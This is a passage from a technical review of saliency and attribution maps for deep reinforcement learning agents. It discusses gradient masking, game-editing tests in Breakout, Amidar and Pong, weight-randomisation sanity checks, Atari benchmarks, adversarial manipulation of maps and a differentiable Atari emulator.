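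The remedy works in three steps. The researchers compute the gradient of the agent's value estimate with respect to the image $o$. They then keep only the pixels with the largest gradients and mask the rest, which gives a second image $o_\alpha$. Finally, they train the part of the network that encodes images to do two things: predict what the next image's encoding will be after an action, and work out which action led from one image to the next. The network must do both from the full image and from the masked one, with a loss of

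$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{full}}+\beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{masked}}.$$

Varying $\beta$ isolates the effect of the masked images. On four tasks with a simulated walker, the average score was 341 without them, 373 at $\beta=0.2$, 439 at $\beta=0.5$ and 396 at $\beta=1$. Sun and colleagues suggest that too much weight on the bright regions makes the network miss other information about movement. Removing the whole encoder-training step lowered the average from 485 to 352 for a four-legged robot and from 50 to 44 for a robot arm, but only from 602 to 600 for a simulated cheetah.

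This is good evidence that the method improves generalisation to new tasks for some simulated bodies. The tasks reward different things but use the same scenes, so the scores do not show whether the agents would cope better with a changed background. The main experiments also include no adversarial attacks. Depending on fewer pixels might make an agent harder to attack through faint changes across the whole screen, but easier to attack through the pixels it still depends on. Measuring the sum of the absolute derivatives and the largest absolute derivative, before and after this training, would give a first indication of both effects.

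It is also unclear how much the map contributes. Masking any large part of an image gives a network less information, which may improve what it learns regardless of which pixels remain. The tests with different values of $\beta$ compare gradient-based masks with no masks. A run that kept the same number of randomly chosen pixels would show how much of the gain comes from the map.

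## Testing the maps themselves

Several groups have tested attribution maps directly. Some edit the game and check whether an explanation drawn from a map still holds. Others randomise the network's weights to see whether the map changes, or alter the image so that the map changes but the action does not.

### Explanations that nobody tested

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, searched 90 papers that cited the original work on four kinds of map. They found that 11 of the papers used maps as evidence for a total of 46 claims about agents.

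| Kind of map | Claims | Claims that offer an explanation | Claims with further evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 21 | 19 | 0 |
| Blurred patches | 11 | 9 | 1 |
| Hidden objects | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Attention built into the network | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 46 | 40 | 3 |

Gradient maps supported more claims than any other kind, and not one of those claims came with further evidence.

Annasamy and Sycara tested two claims about hidden-object maps by changing the game. They suspected from their maps that a Ms. Pac-Man agent was memorising positions, so they placed an extra pellet beside a path it had taken in training. The agent did not eat it. Their Space Invaders agent mostly shot from the far left, which was effective against the usual triangular formation. When they inverted the triangle, the agent kept shooting from the left and failed to clear the ships.

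### Moving the tunnel and changing the score

Atrey and colleagues then ran three tests of their own in ToyBox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets experimenters edit the game state. They trained agents with A2C on Breakout and on Amidar, in which the player covers a grid of passages while avoiding enemies. For every edited state, they drew a gradient map, a blur map and a hidden-object map.

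They distinguish such edits from distortions, which change pixels but not the game's state. Blurring a patch and adding an adversarial perturbation are both distortions. They are concerned that researchers use distortions to support claims about objects and strategies.

In Breakout, the maps often highlight the tunnel through the bricks, and a popular explanation is that the agent has learned to aim the ball at tunnels. Atrey and colleagues reasoned that, if so, the highlight should follow the tunnel when the bricks shift sideways. Instead, it faded when they shifted the bricks left and grew stronger when they shifted them right. Moving the ball and paddle left as well did not restore the original pattern.

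The highlight therefore depends heavily on where the tunnel is, which undermines a general claim about tunnels. But the experiment measured the map, not the agent's shots. An agent that always digs on the same side could aim well there without learning anything about tunnels elsewhere. Counting how often the ball enters the moved tunnel would test the behaviour directly.

The second test concerned the displayed score in Amidar, which was often as bright on the maps as the player. The game is deterministic, so an agent could use the score to tell how far it has got and which way to turn next. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways and followed the agent for 1,000 steps, averaging over 50 samples. Performance fell by a different amount with each change, typically because the agent died early, but the brightness of the score over time stayed close to what it was without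 the change.

This result partly supports the maps, because they highlighted the score and the agent did depend on it. But the maps did not show how much harm each edit would do. The table gives the correlation between the change in reward and the change in the score's brightness.

| Edit to the displayed score | Hidden-object map | Blur map | Gradient map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | −0.10 | not given |
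| Random number every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | −0.02 | 0.281 |
| Fixed throughout | 0.041 | −0.02 | 0.286 |
| Counting down from 3,000 | 0.119 | −0.09 | 0.261 |

Atrey and colleagues write that all but one of the hidden-object correlations are insignificant, but their table gives p-values below 0.001 for three of the four. Those p-values probably overstate the certainty, since successive steps of a game are not independent. Even the highest correlation, 0.286, accounts for only 8% of the variation. Some of that correlation may arise because they froze the reward and set the brightness to zero after a death, which could make both differences from normal play grow together.

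In the third test, the researchers checked an impression from watching the maps that enemies look brighter when close to the player. On the hidden-object maps, the correlation between distance and brightness ranged from −0.30 to 0.12 across the five enemies. When the researchers moved the enemies themselves, its absolute value never exceeded 0.06.

They report no correlation for the other two maps either, but those results are less clear. On the blur maps, all five correlations in normal play were between −0.19 and −0.32, so closer enemies were somewhat brighter. For the gradient maps with moved enemies, the table lists a slope, correlation and p-value of 0 for every enemy. A p-value of 0 would mean overwhelming evidence of an effect, so these entries cannot all be right, and this part of the test provides little evidence. Distance on the screen is also a poor measure of danger in Amidar,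 because a nearby enemy may have no short route to the player.

### The opponent's paddle in Pong

*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* reports a much more serious dependence in Pong. Its agents failed in an edited version of the game that hid the opponent but did not change how it played. This suggests that they had been positioning their own paddle by copying the opponent's height.

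The maps had not revealed this, because the opponent's paddle could also be bright on the map of an agent that aims past it. Even the failing agent's map did not clearly show why it failed.

A Pong screen without an opponent never occurs in training, so the agents might have failed only because the screen was unfamiliar. An earlier experiment makes this less likely. *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) describes agents trained on a custom version of Pong against an opponent that always follows the ball, as the Atari opponent does. These agents often scored the full 21 points against that opponent, but they did no better than random play against a person or an opponent that follows the ball only while it approaches.

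The opponent was visible in that experiment, so an unfamiliar picture cannot explain the result. The result could come from a memorised sequence of moves, which would fail against a new opponent, but such a sequence should still have worked against the invisible opponent, which played exactly as before. The two experiments used different agents, but reliance on the opponent's paddle is the simplest explanation of both results.

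Greydanus and colleagues had also concluded from their maps that a Pong agent had overfitted to its opponent, but they inferred that it had memorised a sequence. If the agent had been copying the opponent, the opponent's paddle should have been bright on their maps, and it was not.

Delfosse and colleagues found the shortcut with agents whose decisions a person can read. These agents list the objects on the screen, compute relations between them, such as distances, and then choose an action with a decision tree. Removing the opponent's position from the distances forced the agents to use the ball, which corrected the fault.

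### Randomising the weights

If a map explains what a network has learned, it should change when the network's trained weights are replaced with random ones. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) test this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by randomising the weights layer by layer, from the output down, and comparing each new map with the original. In another version, they randomise only one layer. For a linear function $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, the gradient map is $(w_1,w_2)$, so changing the weights always changes the map.

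According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), plain gradient maps changed greatly as the network's weights were randomised, while guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals on the backward pass, gave much the same map throughout. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) likewise reports that methods with an unmodified backward pass are sensitive to random weights. For integrated gradients, the rank correlation between the original and new maps fell to nearly zero as soon as the output layer was randomised.

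A small example shows how guided backpropagation can produce nearly the same map for different weights. Suppose each pixel feeds 100 hidden units that copy its value, and each unit's output weight is randomly +1 or −1. The true derivative at a lit pixel is the sum of 100 random signs, typically about 10 in size, and a new set of weights gives an unrelated value. Guided backpropagation drops the negative weights and adds up the positive ones, giving about 50 at every lit pixel, give or take 5, for almost any set of weights. At a black pixel the units are inactive and the value is 0, so the map is a slightly noisy copy of the picture.

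Passing the test is only weak evidence for a map, since a map of pure noise would pass if the noise depended on the weights. The result also depends on the images. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), networks had to classify images containing several objects by only one of them, such as the digit rather than the shape. On these tasks, both plain and guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, and their maps differed visibly from those of a random network, so the test did not favour either method.

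An image with a single object on a plain background is a poor test because any map that follows edges will highlight the object, whatever the network has learned. Many Atari screens have the same problem, since they show only a few bright objects on such a background. Rosynski and colleagues reject the criticism of guided backpropagation for game-playing agents, but they base this on watching the maps and report no test with random weights. A highlight on the ball or the submarine does not show that the map reflects what the agent has learned, because an edge detector would find those objects too.

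They have better evidence that the guided maps of these agents depended on the weights to some extent. The maps differed between the value and advantage streams on the same frame, and an edge detector that ignored the weights could not produce that difference. The contrast between positive and negative values also grew as agents improved. How much the maps depended on the weights is still unknown, but randomising the layers of one of the agents would be an easy way to find out.

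### Benchmarks on Atari agents

In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) applied the weight-randomisation test to DQN agents for Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout. They compared five methods that produce maps by altering the image, including the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues. They did not include any gradient maps.

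The blur map depended much less on the output layer than a similar map made by covering patches of the screen. This may be because the blur map's formula adds up the squared changes in all the outputs, and a random output layer roughly preserves the overall size of the changes it receives from the layer below. The map can therefore look much the same even after the network's ranking of actions has become random. A map that tracked only the chosen action would not have this problem. Huber and colleagues built one to investigate the cause, along with a variant that uses black instead of blur.

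Their other test starts with a fully altered screen and uncovers 84 pixels at a time, brightest on the map first. If the map ranks the pixels well, the output for the agent's original action should recover quickly. They measured both the Q-value and the advantage, because a Q-value mostly reflects how good the state is. Performance differed considerably between the two, so a map that ranks pixels well for the state's value may not rank them well for the choice of action. They also tuned the maps' settings on this same measure, using a small set of states, so all five maps probably look better than they would with ordinary settings.

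*Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2020) includes gradient maps in a comparison that tries to predict an agent's action from its map. The method finds the action that the map links most strongly to each object on the screen, then predicts the most common of these actions among objects within a certain distance of the player. If the map links three nearby pellets to going west and two to going north, the prediction is west. A map's score is the share of frames in which the prediction matches the agent's action.

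Hiding one object at a time gave the best predictions in most cases, ahead of plain gradients, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. Chen and colleagues suggest that the gradient methods do worse because they average over images that never occur in the game. This cannot explain the result for the plain gradient, which uses only the actual image. A simpler explanation is that the vote is about the effect of an object's presence, which hiding the object measures directly. The gradient measures the effect of making the object's pixels slightly brighter.

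They also altered all the objects at a given distance from Pac-Man and recorded how often the agent's action changed. Distant objects had very little influence, although some maps gave them very high scores.

One weakness of tests that cover up parts of an image is that the result depends on what replaces the covered pixels. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) compared seven kinds of map for a network that classifies breast scans. They removed regions in order of brightness and measured the average confidence that remained, so a lower score means a better map. When they replaced the regions with black, the best map scored 0.346, barely better than the 0.355 for removing regions in random order. When they made the network skip the regions altogether, the best maps scored 0.336 and random order scored 0.512.

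The black used to mask the scans lay far outside the range of real scan values, so it probably confused the network whichever regions it covered. This problem should be smaller on Atari, where black is an ordinary screen value. However, blacking out a dark pixel removes nothing, which also limits KMAP.

### Changing the map but not the action

An attacker can also target the map. *Seven Myths in Machine Learning Research* (2019) describes an experiment on image classifiers in which an imperceptible perturbation greatly distorted the plain gradient map without changing the classification. The same attack worked on integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a method that compares the network's activations with those for a reference image. Poolpol and colleagues cite two other papers that found the same sensitivity.

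The reason is that the decision and the map depend on different properties of the network. For a small perturbation $\eta$ of a smooth network, the action gap $G$ and its gradient $g$ change by approximately

$$\Delta G\approx g^\top\eta,\qquad \Delta g\approx H\eta,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. An attacker can look for an $\eta$ that makes the first change small and the second large. In a ReLU network, the perturbation has to switch some units on or off.

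In the toy policy with the extra term $-100\max(0,\,x_4-0.51)$, a small change to one pixel can alter the gradient map without changing the action. The gap is initially 0.3, and pixel 4, at a value of 0.5, is the darkest on the map, with a derivative of 1. Raising that pixel by three grey levels, or 3/255, switches on the hidden unit and changes the derivative to −99. Pixel 4 becomes by far the brightest on the map, ahead of pixel 1 at 20. The gap shrinks to 0.14 but stays positive, so the action is the same.

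Both maps in this example are correct for their own images, because the policy is much more sensitive to pixel 4 after the change. The derivative still measures sensitivity at each frame, but the example is a reason not to treat one frame's map as a description of the policy in general. The published experiments used image classifiers, so it is unclear how easily an attacker could do this to an Atari policy.

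### An Atari console with known workings

The differentiable Atari console that Maier and colleagues presented in June 2026 has two versions. They ran both on 64 games alongside the emulator that DeepMind released with DQN. In every game, both versions matched the emulator's 128 bytes of memory and all its pixels on every frame.

A console works with whole numbers and yes-or-no decisions, so most of its true derivatives are zero or undefined. Maier and colleagues rewrite each operation to give the same result and have a usable derivative. For example, they read memory by multiplying each byte by 1 if it is at the requested address and by 0 otherwise, then adding up the products. If the memory holds $(5,9,2)$ and the program requests the second byte, the result is $0\cdot5+1\cdot9+0\cdot2=9$. The derivative of this result is 1 with respect to the second byte and 0 with respect to the others,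 which shows where the value came from.

For a decision such as whether the program jumps to another instruction, they use a device called a straight-through estimator:

$$\mathrm{STE}=\text{soft}+\mathrm{sg}(\text{hard}-\text{soft}).$$

Here "hard" is the exact result, "soft" is a smooth approximation to it, and $\mathrm{sg}$ makes the program treat its contents as a constant when it differentiates. The expression therefore has the value of "hard" and the derivative of "soft". This derivative is a surrogate gradient, a useful stand-in for the console's true derivative.

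Maier and colleagues demonstrated this on the joystick in Space Invaders. The joystick moves the player's cannon, but the cannon's position is a whole number, so the ordinary gradient from joystick to screen is zero everywhere. Anyone reading it as a map would conclude that the joystick has no effect. With a smooth approximation of the position, all the gradient for pushing right fell on the cannon. The reverse calculation, from cannon to joystick, gave +35.7 for right, −35.7 for left and zero for up and down. They could verify these results because the console's wiring is known.

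This ground truth stops at the pixels, and Maier and colleagues state that they neither study a trained agent nor rank attribution methods. A researcher could combine the emulator with a policy's gradient map by using the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial G}{\partial m}=\sum_i\frac{\partial G}{\partial s_i}\,\frac{\partial s_i}{\partial m},$$

where $m$ is a byte of memory such as the ball's height. The first factor comes from the map and the second from the emulator, with the screen's conversion to the policy's input included. The result would estimate how the action gap responds to moving the ball, which is closer to what most readers of maps want to know. Changing the byte and running the policy again would check it.

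This would not help much with adversarial perturbations. Few perturbed images correspond to any state of the console's memory, so the emulator could not produce most of the images on which the policy fails.

### Claims about meaning and claims about sensitivity

How much these criticisms matter depends on what a map is used to show. Saying "the agent aims at the tunnel" implies that the network recognises tunnels, rather than just a patch of the screen where tunnels usually appear, and that this recognition guides its shots. Many different networks could produce the same bright patch on a map, so even an accurate map cannot establish this claim on its own.

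A plain gradient map supports a narrower claim, that the chosen output changes fastest along a certain direction from the current image. This follows from the definition of a derivative, so moving a tunnel or manipulating a frame cannot refute it. The objection of Atrey and colleagues to distortions also does not apply here, because an adversarial perturbation is itself a distortion, and the question is how the network responds to it. This guarantee does not extend to guided backpropagation, because its values are not derivatives of the output.

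The narrower claim does not cover whether the direction is useful to the policy, whether changing the action would reduce reward, or the effect of larger changes, such as replacing the digits of Amidar's score.

Descriptions of attribution maps can easily go beyond which pixels a network is sensitive to and make claims about what those pixels represent to it. For example, Korkmaz identifies a bright block in BankHeist as the fuel gauge. The network's response to those pixels was measured, but it is still a hypothesis that the network uses them to track fuel. Changing only the fuel level in the game would test this.
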